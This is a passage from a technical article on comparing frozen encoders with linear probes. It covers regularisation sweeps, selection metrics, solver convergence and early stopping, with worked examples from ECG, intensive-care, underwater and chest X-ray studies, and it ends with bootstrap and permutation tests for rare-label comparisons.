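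Some of the 16 settings can be near-duplicates. Suppose every raw feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. The $a^2$ rule then implies that raw features with $C=10$ give the same probe as standardised features with $C=0.1$, and raw features with $C=1$ match standardised ones with $C=0.01$. The other two raw settings correspond to standardised features with $C=0.001$ and $C=0.0001$, which are outside the standardised half of the grid. If raw features perform better, this could be because their relative sizes are informative or because the probe needed a stronger penalty.

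Berger and colleagues used the sweep to find a suitable probe for each encoder and label, and did not isolate the effect of each choice. Their scores therefore don't show whether standardisation, $C$ or class weighting mattered most, or whether one fixed setting would have ranked the encoders in the same order. One could find out by rerunning the selection with part of the grid removed, for example with only the eight standardised settings, and comparing the rankings.

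### The selection metric

Berger and colleagues select by validation loss but do not specify whether that loss includes class weights, which affects the sweep's comparison of balanced and unweighted probes. Suppose 2.5% of cases are positive for a label and the encoder carries no information about it. The unweighted probe predicts 2.5% for everyone, for an average log loss of 0.12, while the balanced probe predicts 50%, for a loss of 0.69. An informative encoder narrows the gap, but an unweighted validation loss still favours unweighted probes because the balanced probes' probabilities are too high. A balanced validation loss has the opposite bias.

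Neither bias has much effect on AUROC or AUPRC, the scores that the study reports, because shifting the intercept does not change them. Selecting on unweighted validation loss could therefore reject a balanced probe that ranks patients better. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting $\log(s_1/s_0)$ from the balanced probe's intercept before computing the loss, or by selecting on a ranking metric, as Muthyala and colleagues did in their study of chest X-ray encoders.

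Log loss has an advantage over accuracy in small validation sets because it responds to any change in the predicted probabilities. The smallest brain-scan task in the study by Ye and colleagues has about 46 validation participants, so accuracy can only change in steps of 2.2 percentage points and several penalty strengths may tie. Ye and colleagues select by log loss for classification, although they report accuracy and F1. However, log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so selecting by it tends to give a stronger penalty than selecting by accuracy or AUROC would.

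Accuracy also depends on how many predictions lie near the cut-off. Restrepo and colleagues refitted their probes for 16 encoders of retinal photographs on ten bootstrap samples, and each encoder's mean AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004. For two of the encoders, accuracy changed more than this although AUROC was fairly stable. A sweep that selects by accuracy could therefore choose a different setting because predictions crossed the cut-off, even when the ranking of patients has hardly changed.

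### One setting per label or one for everything

Choosing the penalty separately for each label lets it suit that label, but each choice then depends only on that label's validation positives. An analyst could instead average the validation loss over all 23 labels in a dataset and choose one setting per encoder. This makes the choice much less noisy, but the setting may suit some labels badly. A plain average also gives common labels the most influence, because their losses are larger.

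Some studies choose their settings once for all their experiments. In *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026) classified underwater photographs into 20 categories. They tried five values of $C$ from 0.1 to 1,000 on ten random splits of the training data, and used the best, $C=100$, from then on.

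Rost and colleagues' later experiments ranged from one labelled image per category, or 20 images in total, to all 6,559 training images. The selection runs had each trained on about 5,200 images. Because the best $C$ can depend on the number of examples, $C = 100$ may be a poor choice for 20 images, and they list the lack of a separate search for each label budget as a limitation. The search also used labels that someone with 20 labelled images would not have. A strict test of learning from few labels would count the validation labels as part of the budget.

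### Grid width and edges

If the selected value of $C$ is the smallest or largest in the grid, the best value may lie outside the grid, and the encoder may score lower than it would with that value. In the EEG study mentioned earlier, the selected value was at the edge of the grid for more than a third of the tuned probes. A grid that is too narrow biases a comparison when it lowers one encoder's score more than another's.

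Even a wide grid of $C$ values can be too narrow when encoders' features differ in scale. The ECG grid spans a factor of 1,000 in $C$. If one encoder's raw features are 11 times as large as another's, its best $C$ is 121 times smaller, other things being equal, which is a shift of over two-thirds of the grid's width on a logarithmic scale. Standardising the features removes this problem.

The number of training examples also shifts the range of penalty strengths that a sweep covers. Berger and colleagues repeated their probing with 1% of the training data, or about 170 recordings for the conduction fault. At the same $C$, the penalty is a hundred times as strong on this subset, so the strongest penalty in the full-data sweep equals the second weakest in the 1% sweep. Whether this affected any result depends on how often the selected $C$ was the largest or smallest value tried.

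If the best value of $C$ is at the edge of the grid, the remedy is to extend the grid until the best value lies inside it or the validation score stops changing. A best value at the weak-regularisation end is harmless if the score barely changes there, as with the six intensive-care probes mentioned earlier. A wide range usually matters more than fine steps, because a tenfold change in $C$ often changes the score only slightly.

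### Ties and refitting

Ties are common when the selection metric is coarse. If a label has two validation positives, every setting that ranks both above all the negatives has an AUROC of 1. Software often keeps the first tied setting in the list, so the order of the grid can determine the result. A better rule is to choose the strongest penalty among the tied settings or, more cautiously, the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best.

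After choosing the settings, the analyst can keep the winning probe or refit it with the same settings on the combined training and validation data. Ye and colleagues keep the probe they fitted on the training data. Muthyala and colleagues refit on the full training set, as is usual after cross-validation, because they had trained each candidate probe on only four-fifths of it.

The underwater study gives an idea of how much refitting can gain. With $C$ fixed, probes trained on random 80% subsets of the training data had an average F1 across categories of 90.9% on the test set, while a probe trained on all of it reached 91.5%. The difference of 0.6 points is about one standard deviation of the scores from the 80% subsets, but it could still decide a close comparison between a paper that refits and one that doesn't.

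Refitting also weakens the penalty slightly relative to the average loss, because $C$ multiplies a sum over more examples. Ye and colleagues use 60% of participants for training and 20% for validation, so refitting on both would increase the sum by a third. This increase is small compared with the tenfold steps in most grids.

### Choosing among sixteen settings with two positives

Posterior myocardial infarction, damage to the back wall of the heart, is one of the rarest labels in the ECG study. It has 13 training positives, two validation positives and two test positives. Seven of the 131 labels have only two validation positives and another six have just one, yet the study compares 16 settings on each label.

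The two positive patients dominate the validation loss even though the set contains about 2,100 recordings. A probe that predicts the base rate of 0.08% for everyone has a loss of about 7.1 on each positive and less than 0.001 on each negative, so the two positives contribute about 90% of the total loss. A setting that suits these two patients is therefore chosen whether or not it would suit others with the same condition.

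To see how unreliable this is, suppose setting A assigns a higher probability than setting B to 70% of all patients with the condition, and B does so for the other 30%, by equally large margins. Both settings do equally well on patients without the condition. The validation loss then favours whichever setting does better on more of the validation patients with the condition, and a coin toss breaks ties.

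| Validation positives | Chance of choosing the worse setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 54 | 0.1% |

With two positives, the worse setting wins outright 9% of the time and ties 42% of the time. A coin toss breaks the ties, so the analyst chooses the worse setting 30% of the time. The second patient does not make the choice more reliable. With 54 positives, as for the conduction fault, the analyst chooses the worse setting about once in a thousand times.

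Trying more settings makes it more likely that the best validation score is inflated by chance. If 16 settings were equally good and the errors in their validation scores were independent and normally distributed, the best score would exceed the true value by 1.77 standard errors on average. The excess is smaller in practice because real settings produce similar probes and share the same validation patients, but it is still the reason to report a test score instead of the winning validation score. The test score remains an unbiased estimate of the selected probe's performance. It is less informative about the encoder, because another draw of validation patients might have led to a different probe.

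Confidence intervals often omit the variation that comes from choosing settings on validation data. Berger and colleagues resample the test set 1,000 times but keep the selected probes fixed, so their intervals reflect only the choice of test patients. Ye and colleagues repeat the selection in five runs, each time redrawing the validation and test sets from the same pool of participants. The spread of their scores therefore includes some of the variation from selection, though the training participants never change.

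When a label has few positives, cross-validation makes better use of them. With five folds, each of the 15 training and validation positives for posterior infarction would serve as a validation case once, but the sweep would need 80 fits instead of 16. Each patient's recordings should stay in the same fold, or the sweep may choose too weak a penalty. For labels with only one or two positives in total, no method can select a setting reliably, and it is safer to use one chosen on other labels.

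### What published studies do

A prominent 2021 comparison of image encoders already included the sweep. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. They chose the L2 penalty for each dataset on validation data, from 96 values spread over twelve orders of magnitude. To save computing time, they started with seven widely spaced values and narrowed the search around the best one. They then added the validation data back to the training data for the final fit. They preferred linear probes to fine-tuning partly because fine-tuning has many more settings, which makes it harder to compare encoders fairly.

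Practice still varies, as the table shows. Its last row is the medical-image study from the section on standardisation, which uses a fixed recipe.

| Study | Features and class weights | Values of $C$ | How the setting is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ECG | Standardised or raw, balanced or unweighted | 0.01 to 10 | For each encoder and label, by validation loss |
| Ye and colleagues, brain scans | Standardised | Tuned | For each encoder, task and run, by validation log loss |
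| Muthyala and colleagues, chest X-rays | Standardised, balanced | 0.01 to 10 | For each probe, by AUROC in five-fold cross-validation |
| Rost and colleagues, underwater images | Unit length, balanced | 100, from a search over 0.1 to 1,000 | Once, on ten splits of the training data |
| Almpanakis and Kreshuk, medical images | Standardised | 1 | Library default |

The values of $C$ are not directly comparable across rows. Rost and colleagues scale each embedding of 768 features to unit length, so their $C=100$ corresponds to roughly 100/768 = 0.13 on standardised features. This is close to the middle of the range that the chest X-ray study searched, even though $C=100$ looks like a very weak penalty.

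### A fixed recipe or a tuned probe

A fixed recipe needs no validation labels and only one fit per encoder and label. It has no selection noise, and other researchers can reproduce it exactly. If researchers choose the recipe before seeing the results, they can't adjust it to favour their own encoder. It also shows how well an encoder works for someone who won't tune anything.

A fixed recipe favours some encoders over others, as the earlier results for MoCo v3 under DINO's recipe and for LucaOne at different values of $C$ show. The chest X-ray encoders output between 512 and 4,096 features, and a single $C$ is unlikely to suit both extremes.

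Tuning measures how well a linear probe can do on each encoder, which is closer to what researchers usually claim to measure in these comparisons. It also removes much of the dependence on arbitrary feature scales. But it needs validation labels and more computing time, and it gives researchers more decisions, some of which they could make after seeing the results.

Tuning is easier to justify when a label has dozens of validation positives, because selection errors are then small compared with the losses a mismatched recipe can cause. When a label has only a few, an analyst could standardise the features and choose one $C$ per encoder across many labels. The analyst can also report results under a fixed recipe with almost no extra computation, since that recipe is usually one of the settings in the sweep. If the tuned and fixed recipes rank the encoders in the same order, the choice between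 them does not matter for that comparison.

### Equal effort for everything compared

Tuning one encoder's probe while leaving another's at the default settings gives the tuned encoder an advantage unrelated to its embeddings. This bias arises even when the settings are properly chosen on validation data, because the sweep finds real improvements for one encoder and the other gets no sweep. A fair comparison therefore requires the same search for every encoder, with a grid wide enough for all of them. Ye and colleagues apply the same probe search to their own encoders and to the published ones they compare against.

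The encoder's own settings also need to be chosen on data kept out of the final comparison. Ye and colleagues used probe scores on five tasks to choose the size, training data and training length of their encoders. They fixed these choices before comparing the encoders with published ones on six tasks from other datasets. Choosing by the scores on those six tasks would have given their encoders an unfair advantage.

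Comparisons with published scores rarely involve equal tuning. Rost and colleagues report an average F1 of 91.5% for their probe, against 88.9% for ConvNeXt, an image network that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. They tuned the probe themselves but took the ConvNeXt score from the earlier paper, which reports a single result with no measure of variation. The probe's 95% confidence interval runs from 89.0% to 93.7%, so it barely excludes the ConvNeXt score even before allowing for uncertainty in that score. They also note that their encoder was pretrained on about a thousand times as many images. The result shows that a probe can compete with a fine-tuned network on this task, but not which would score higher with equal tuning and pretraining.

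*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with strong baselines. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a much longer vector of mostly zeros, in the hope that each entry stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers had hoped that these features would make better inputs for probes than the original activations, especially when labels are scarce or noisy. The study tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, using tuned logistic regressions and other standard classifiers on the original activations as baselines.

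The sparse-feature probes scored best on some datasets, but any method will sometimes do so by chance when several are compared on many datasets. The researchers therefore simulated an analyst who picks the method with the best validation AUROC for each dataset, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the sparse-feature probes. Adding the sparse-feature probes did not consistently improve the test scores. If the researchers had compared them with only a single untuned baseline, the same features could easily have looked like an improvement.

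## Solvers, stopping rules and convergence

Giving every encoder's probe the same search is fair only if each fit gets close to the minimum of its objective. With an L2 penalty, the logistic objective is convex and has a single minimum, so any two solvers that converge produce the same probe. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, checked this for the solver in their framework for comparing encoders of satellite and aerial images, and its predicted probabilities matched scikit-learn's to within 0.001 for $C$ from 0.01 to 100. Many published probes stop before converging, after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), so their scores also depend on the solver, the learning rate and the stopping rule.

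### How solvers reach the minimum

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of training examples, which makes the steps quick to compute but noisy. The loss on each batch has a slightly different minimum, so with a constant learning rate the weights end up moving around the minimum for the full training set. Researchers therefore lower the rate during training, but if they lower it too soon, the weights almost stop changing before they get close to that minimum.

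L-BFGS, the usual alternative, computes the gradient over all the training data and estimates the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Suppose a probe has one weight, and raising it by 0.5 changes the gradient from −2 to −1. At that rate, raising it by another 0.5 would bring the gradient to zero, so L-BFGS tries a step of 0.5. For a 1,000-class probe on 2,048 features, the full matrix of second derivatives would have about 4.2 trillion entries, so instead of building it, L-BFGS estimates the curvature from the last few changes in the weights and the gradient. It then tries different step lengths until the objective has fallen far enough, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a learning rate.

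### Early stopping as a penalty

Near its minimum the average loss is roughly quadratic. In a direction with curvature $h$, gradient descent that starts from zero with learning rate $\eta$ covers this fraction of the distance to the unpenalised solution in $t$ steps:

$$1-(1-\eta h)^t \;\approx\; 1-e^{-\eta h t}.$$

An L2 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ relative to the average loss shrinks the weight to a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of the same solution. When both fractions are small they are about $\eta h t$ and $h/\lambda$, which are equal if $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. Since $\lambda$ equals $1/(Cn)$ in scikit-learn's convention, stopping after $t$ steps acts roughly like setting

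$$C = \frac{\eta t}{n}.$$

A probe trained on 10,000 examples for 100 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.1 therefore behaves somewhat like one trained with $C=0.001$, even without an explicit penalty.

The effect on each feature depends on its scale. With balanced classes, the curvature at the start is a quarter of the feature's variance. After those 100 steps, the weight on a feature with a standard deviation of 1 has covered 92% of the distance, while the weight on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 has covered 2.5%, or 22% if the learning rate is raised to 1. This is the $a^2\eta$ rule from the section on standardisation, and here it acts as regularisation. Standardising gives every feature the same variance, but if features are correlated, some directions still have much less variance than others. If an encoder's information about the label lies in those directions, a cap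 on epochs puts that encoder at a disadvantage.

Early stopping can also change the direction of the boundary. Without a penalty, gradient descent on the five points from the first section ends up weighting both features equally, but its first step from zero moves the weights in the direction (2, −1.5). Stopping there would give the second feature a negative weight, as in the heavily regularised fit at $C=0.01$.

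### Evidence from image probes

*Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) found that probes trained by stochastic gradient descent can converge slowly, that their scores depend on the learning-rate schedule, and that training for about 500 epochs gave higher accuracy. Later recipes often use far fewer epochs. *VICRegL* (2022), which describes its procedure as common practice, trains for 100 epochs and reports the best result over several learning rates, including 30, 10 and 1. With the number of epochs fixed, varying the learning rate by a factor of 30 is much like varying $C$ by the same factor.

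In *The Evaluation of Unsupervised Representation Learning Methods*, Morales Flores (2021) tested when the two kinds of solver agree. The data were 2,048-feature embeddings of 64,000 ImageNet photographs, 64 per class, from a network trained with labels. The first task was to predict the class, and the second was to predict which of five regions of the image was brightest. Unpenalised probes fitted by L-BFGS classified 99.97% of the training images correctly on the first task and 44% on the second, so the classes were almost perfectly separable on the first task and far from separable on the second. Morales Flores then ran stochastic gradient descent for 5,000 epochs with six initial learning rates from 0.01 to 1,000 and six batch sizes.

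On the brightness task, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reached a test loss within 0.03 of the L-BFGS result at every batch size. On the class task, no combination of learning rate and batch size came close to the L-BFGS test loss of 9.18. Gradient descent at learning rates up to 10 ended between about 1.1 and 2.5. Each of these lower losses matched that of an L-BFGS fit with some strength of L2 penalty. One also matched an unpenalised L-BFGS fit that Morales Flores had stopped after about six iterations, 3% of the full run.

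So 5,000 epochs were not enough to remove the hidden penalty, which helped in this case. The size of the gap is weak evidence about accuracy, though, because as an unpenalised probe's weights grow, the log loss on misclassified images rises even if no predicted class changes. Morales Flores's broader concern still applies to comparisons of encoders, because a good score may come from the solver's implicit regularisation and be mistaken for a quality of the representation.

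### The cost of converging

The main reason to stop early is to save time, because every L-BFGS iteration needs the whole training set. Morales Flores considered L-BFGS intractable on all of ImageNet. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), a paper on self-supervised image encoders, used it to test transfer to other datasets, with a search over 45 penalty strengths. By 2024, graphics cards had made L-BFGS feasible on all of ImageNet. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) reports a search over 96 penalty strengths that took about eight hours on one card, or five minutes per strength, with a cap of 1,000 iterations per fit. On small datasets, the same search took a few minutes.

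Lehmann and colleagues timed L-BFGS against the Adam optimiser on two encoders and five datasets, with eight values of $C$. Adam also needed a learning rate, so they tried 12 rates from 0.00001 to 3 for each $C$. Each Adam run stopped after 2,000 epochs, or earlier if an epoch failed to improve the best training objective by more than 0.000001.

| | L-BFGS | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fits | 80 | 960 |
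| Total time | 1.4 minutes | 72.5 minutes |
| Mean time per fit | about 1 second | about 4.5 seconds |
| Mean test accuracy of the selected probes | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The total differs by a factor of 52, including a factor of 12 from the search over learning rates. L-BFGS matched or beat Adam on eight of the ten pairs of encoder and dataset, even though Adam had twelve times as many candidates to choose from on the validation data. The mean gap of 0.3 points is weak evidence that either solver yields better probes, because the 95% interval around a single score typically extended 0.7 to 3.0 points either side, depending on the dataset. Lehmann and colleagues did not report whether the solver changed which of the two encoders scored higher. In a separate test with five encoders, leaving $C$ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered scores by 1.6 points on average and by up to 7.8, so tuning the penalty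 mattered more than choosing between two well-tuned solvers.

### Three training methods on intensive-care records

*SLICES*, a benchmark of encoders for intensive-care records, provides the most direct evidence on whether an epoch cap distorts a comparison. It compares three self-supervised methods on two US databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD, separately and combined (207,515 intensive-care stays in total). All three methods train the same small network on the first 24 hours of each stay. Masked autoencoding (MAE) reconstructs the measurements in hidden hours, JEPA predicts the embeddings of hidden hours, and the contrastive method learns to match two partial views of the same stay.

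The original probes trained for at most 50 epochs, stopping early if the validation score had not improved for ten. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the rate decayed towards zero during training, so on MIMIC-IV a weight could move by only about 2 in the full 50 epochs. The stated weight decay of 0.05 would have shrunk it by about a tenth over the same period. The epoch limit was therefore probably a stronger regulariser than the weight decay.

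In response to reviewers' questions, the SLICES team refitted every classification probe with L-BFGS, run to convergence, on the same embeddings, data splits and test patients. They settled the new protocol before computing any test scores with it. The table gives mean AUPRC over five runs with different splits.

| Data | Outcome | MAE, capped | JEPA, capped | Contrastive, capped | MAE, converged | JEPA, converged | Contrastive, converged |
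|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Death within a day | 0.284 | 0.188 | 0.205 | 0.309 | 0.208 | 0.239 |
| Combined | Death in hospital | 0.470 | 0.357 | 0.392 | 0.470 | 0.363 | 0.395 |
| Combined | Kidney injury | 0.447 | 0.327 | 0.396 | 0.451 | 0.332 | 0.402 |
| eICU-CRD | Death within a day | 0.276 | 0.199 | 0.195 | 0.287 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| eICU-CRD | Death in hospital | 0.439 | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.439 | 0.359 | 0.356 |
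| eICU-CRD | Kidney injury | 0.361 | 0.268 | 0.286 | 0.366 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| MIMIC-IV | Death within a day | 0.312 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.357 | 0.298 | 0.322 |
| MIMIC-IV | Death in hospital | 0.510 | 0.415 | 0.458 | 0.520 | 0.440 | 0.471 |
| MIMIC-IV | Kidney injury | 0.504 | 0.410 | 0.478 | 0.510 | 0.433 | 0.492 |

The converged probe scored higher in 132 of 135 runs, by 0.017 on average. The three methods still kept their order in all nine comparisons, on both AUROC and AUPRC, and MAE beat the other two methods in every run under both probes.

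The cap exaggerated MAE's lead. MAE's margin over the runner-up shrank in all nine comparisons. It fell most for death within a day on MIMIC-IV, from 0.059 to 0.035, because contrastive learning gained 0.068 and MAE gained 0.045. That 0.023 difference could have reversed the ranking if their scores had been closer. The stability of second and third place on eICU-CRD deserves less weight, because JEPA and contrastive learning were within 0.005 of each other on both death outcomes before and after the change.

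Convergence produced the largest gains for death within a day, the rarest outcome at 1.6% of stays. With so few deaths, the validation score is noisy, and 82% of the capped probes for this outcome stopped before epoch 50. When the team reran the capped recipe on fixed embeddings with five different starting weights, the result for this outcome was unstable. For the other two outcomes, 93% to 96% of the probes reached the cap, and converging added only 0.004 to 0.012 for each method.

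The 0.017 difference cannot be attributed to convergence alone, because four things changed together. The new probes used L-BFGS run to convergence instead of a capped AdamW run, a tuned penalty instead of a fixed weight decay, and standardised instead of raw embeddings. They also dropped label smoothing, which had replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 to discourage confident predictions. Only the class weights stayed the same. Running the capped recipe's objective to its minimum would isolate the effect of stopping early.

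### Matching the loss to the metric

The fourth SLICES task is to predict how many more days a patient will spend in intensive care. The original probes minimised the squared error, but the benchmark reports the mean absolute error. If five patients stay for another 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 10 days, the single prediction that minimises the squared error is their mean, 3.2 days, whereas the one that minimises the absolute error is their median, 1.5 days.

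| Prediction for everyone | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days (median) | 2.30 | 15.15 |
| 3.2 days (mean) | 2.72 | 12.26 |

Slightly raising a constant prediction increases the absolute error for every patient with a shorter stay and reduces it by the same amount for every patient with a longer one. The total is therefore lowest at the median, where equal numbers of patients fall on either side. Squared error weights each patient by the size of the miss, so the 10-day stay raises the best constant prediction to the mean. The actual data are about as skewed as this example, with means of 2.7 to 3.4 days and medians of 1.3 to 1.5 days. A probe that minimises squared error learns to predict conditional means, which are too high to give a good absolute error.

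The team fitted two probes to each encoder, both to convergence. One used ridge regression, which has a squared-error loss. The other used a Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 0.01 days (about 14 minutes) and linear above that, so it is almost the absolute error. The table gives the mean absolute error in days. The last column gives the error from predicting the training median for everyone.

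| Data | Probe | MAE | JEPA | Contrastive | Median for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Capped, squared | 2.425 | 2.475 | 2.309 | 2.403 |
| Combined | Converged, squared | 2.469 | 2.506 | 2.486 | 2.403 |
| Combined | Converged, absolute | 2.193 | 2.215 | 2.200 | 2.403 |
| eICU-CRD | Capped, squared | 2.191 | 2.249 | 2.139 | 2.176 |
| eICU-CRD | Converged, squared | 2.228 | 2.283 | 2.272 | 2.176 |
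| eICU-CRD | Converged, absolute | 1.992 | 2.024 | 2.018 | 2.176 |
| MIMIC-IV | Capped, squared | 2.755 | 2.679 | 2.592 | 2.733 |
| MIMIC-IV | Converged, squared | 2.774 | 2.750 | 2.757 | 2.733 |
| MIMIC-IV | Converged, absolute | 2.439 | 2.420 | 2.416 | 2.733 |

Under the capped probes, contrastive learning came first on all three datasets and MAE did worse than always predicting the median. When the loss matched the metric, MAE came first on two datasets and last on the third, and all three methods beat the median by 7% to 12%. The differences between methods were then small, at most 0.032 days (about 46 minutes).

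In the middle rows, MAE already ranked first on Combined and eICU-CRD with converged squared-error probes. Switching these probes to the absolute loss swapped only JEPA and contrastive learning on MIMIC-IV, which were nearly tied, so the loss alone does not seem to explain the change in order. The mismatch between squared-error training and the absolute-error metric distorted the ranking through early stopping. The capped probes trained on squared error, but the recipe kept the epoch with the lowest absolute error on validation data, which for contrastive learning was one of the first few. A probe whose predictions start near zero and climb towards the mean passes the median on the way, so the selected probes had probably stopped when their predictions happened to be near the median. On Combined, the undertrained contrastive probe had an error of 2.309, against 2.486 for the converged probe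 with the same loss.

The ridge probes did worse than the median on absolute error, but in every run they did better than the training mean on squared error, which they were trained to reduce.

### Checking convergence

Scikit-learn's L-BFGS stops after 100 iterations by default and issues a warning if it has not met its tolerance. The two L-BFGS fits in Morales Flores's study took 195 and 267 iterations, so the default limit would have cut both short. In their underwater study, Rost and colleagues allowed 5,000 iterations and set the tolerance to 0.00000001. Warnings are easy to overlook in a sweep of thousands of fits, so saving the iteration count next to each score is useful. A fit without a warning has met the solver's tolerance, but that tolerance may still be too loose.

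At the minimum, every component of the gradient is zero. For the candidate probe in the five-point example, with $w=(1,-0.5)$, $b=-1$ and $C=1$, the components are 0.24 and −1.25 for the weights and −0.31 for the intercept, so the probe has not converged. Because the objective includes the penalty $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, once the intercept is at its best value for the current weights, the distance from those weights to the solution is at most the length of the gradient.

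This guarantee applies to the objective that sums the losses. Dividing that objective by $Cn$ to average the losses also divides its gradient by $Cn$. For a probe with 17,100 training recordings and $C=10$, like some in the ECG study, a gradient of 0.0001 on the averaged objective corresponds to 17 on the summed one, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. A fixed tolerance on the averaged objective is therefore loosest where the penalty is weakest. If scores level off at the large-$C$ end of a sweep, it may be only because the solver stops at similar weights each time.

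The most practical test of convergence is to refit the probe with a tolerance a hundred times stricter and a higher iteration limit, then see whether the test score changes by more than the differences between encoders. For gradient-trained probes, a useful second test is to start from different initial weights, which exposed the unstable SLICES results. A flat loss curve is poor evidence of convergence because the loss also stops falling when the schedule has reduced the learning rate to almost nothing. If the classes are separable and the probe has no penalty, the loss has no minimum, so a stricter tolerance only produces larger weights. Adding a small penalty gives the loss a minimum, and the analyst can then report the penalty's strength.

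## Rare labels, uncertainty and random encoders in ECG benchmarks

Even a tuned and fully converged probe is tested on a limited number of patients, and its score would differ with other patients. This sampling error matters a lot in ECG benchmarks, where some labels have only one or two positives in the test set. Berger and colleagues argue that many reported gaps between ECG encoders are no larger than this error. They also found that an encoder with random weights often does about as well as a pretrained one.

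### Six encoders and 131 labels

The five pretrained encoders learned from the same recordings in different ways. CLOCS learned to match the two halves of an ECG, and HeartLang learned to fill in masked parts. KED, MERL and D-BETA also learned from the text reports that accompany the recordings. The sixth encoder is a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with random weights. The study covers six evaluation settings:

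| Setting | Recordings | Labels | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 21,837 | 59 | Diagnoses, waveform shapes and rhythms |
| CPSC2018 | 6,867 | 9 | Rhythms and waveform shapes |
| CSN | 31,898 | 48 | Rhythms and waveform shapes |
| EchoNext | 100,000 | 12 | Structural heart disease seen on ultrasound |
| Heart pressures | 9,226 | 2 | Pressures measured by catheter |
| Forecasting | 426,081 | 1 | Heart failure within a year |

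Each encoder gets one probe per label, tuned with the sweep described earlier. Berger and colleagues measured uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, using 1,000 resamples of the test set.

### The paired bootstrap

Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, which introduces a newer ECG encoder, describe a version of the procedure that resamples patients:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original. Some patients appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.
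2. Score both encoders' probes on this sample, without refitting them.
3. Subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it excludes zero, the gap is significant at the 5% level.

To compare macro-AUROCs, they average over the labels within each resample before subtracting.

Scoring both probes on the same patients narrows the interval because

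$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

When two probes are tested on the same recordings, a sample with many hard cases lowers both scores, so their covariance is usually positive and much of the noise cancels in the difference. Suppose probes A and B classify 100 recordings. Both are right on 80 and wrong on 12, while A alone is right on 6 and B alone on 2. A's accuracy is 86% and B's is 82%. If they had been tested on separate sets of 100, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 4 ± 10 points. On the same 100 recordings, only the eight on which they disagree contribute to the gap, so the interval narrows to about 4 ± 5.5 points, which still includes zero.

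### The paired permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often a gap this large would arise if the two encoders were interchangeable. The analyst swaps the two probes' predictions for each recording with probability one half, then recomputes the gap. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of gaps expected by chance. The p-value is the share of these gaps at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

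In the example, swapping changes nothing on the 92 recordings where both probes are right or both are wrong. The other eight behave like coin tosses, and the probability of a split of 6–2 or more extreme, in either direction, is 74/256, or 0.29. The four-point gap on 100 recordings is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

For AUROC, the analyst should replace each probe's scores with their ranks before swapping. If the sweep chose balanced class weights for one probe and equal weights for the other, the first probe's probabilities are much higher, and swapping the raw scores would scramble the ranking of patients. If one patient has several recordings, the analyst should swap all of that patient's scores together.

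### Overlapping intervals

Two encoders' 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is well supported. On EchoNext's label for a weak left ventricle, MERL has an AUROC of 0.878 (95% interval 0.865–0.892) and the random encoder has 0.856 (0.842–0.870), so the intervals overlap. But even if the two scores were independent, the interval for their difference would be about 0.022 ± 0.019, which excludes zero. A paired comparison would probably narrow it further.

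Berger and colleagues recommend paired comparisons, but they sometimes doubt a difference because the intervals overlap. In an early version of their study, with four encoders, they call the differences on the heart-pressure tasks "suspect" for this reason. For one of the two pressures, MERL scored 0.75 (0.72–0.77) and the random encoder 0.70 (0.67–0.73), a difference that is probably real by the same calculation.

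Intervals can also be too narrow. The forecasting data contain about nine recordings per patient, and Berger and colleagues describe resampling the test set without saying that they kept each patient's recordings together. If a patient's recordings all tend to be easy or all hard, resampling them separately overstates the independent evidence, and the true interval could be up to about three times as wide. In the early version, MERL scored 0.83 and the random encoder 0.78, with intervals less than 0.01 wide, so the gap would remain clear even if the intervals were three times as wide. The conference summary of Berger and colleagues' paper describes performance on these tasks as "marginal beyond random baseline", which means the gain is small, not that there is none.

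The AUROC gap needed for statistical significance depends mostly on the number of test positives. Lewis and colleagues found a gap of 0.9 points significant for thickened heart walls, which had 1,061 positives, but a gap of 6.7 points was not significant for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease with 35 positives. Some gaps will also appear significant by chance when many comparisons are made. Six encoders form 15 pairs, so 131 labels allow 1,965 comparisons. If all the encoders were equally good, about 98 of these would still be significant at the 5% level.

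### How the random encoder compares

The table gives macro-AUROC with all the training labels. PTB-XL has four groups of labels: five broad diagnostic classes (SUPER), 23 narrower diagnoses (SUB), 19 waveform features (FORM) and 12 rhythms (RHYTHM).

| Labels | Random | CLOCS | HeartLang | KED | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL SUPER | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
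| PTB-XL SUB | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.899 |
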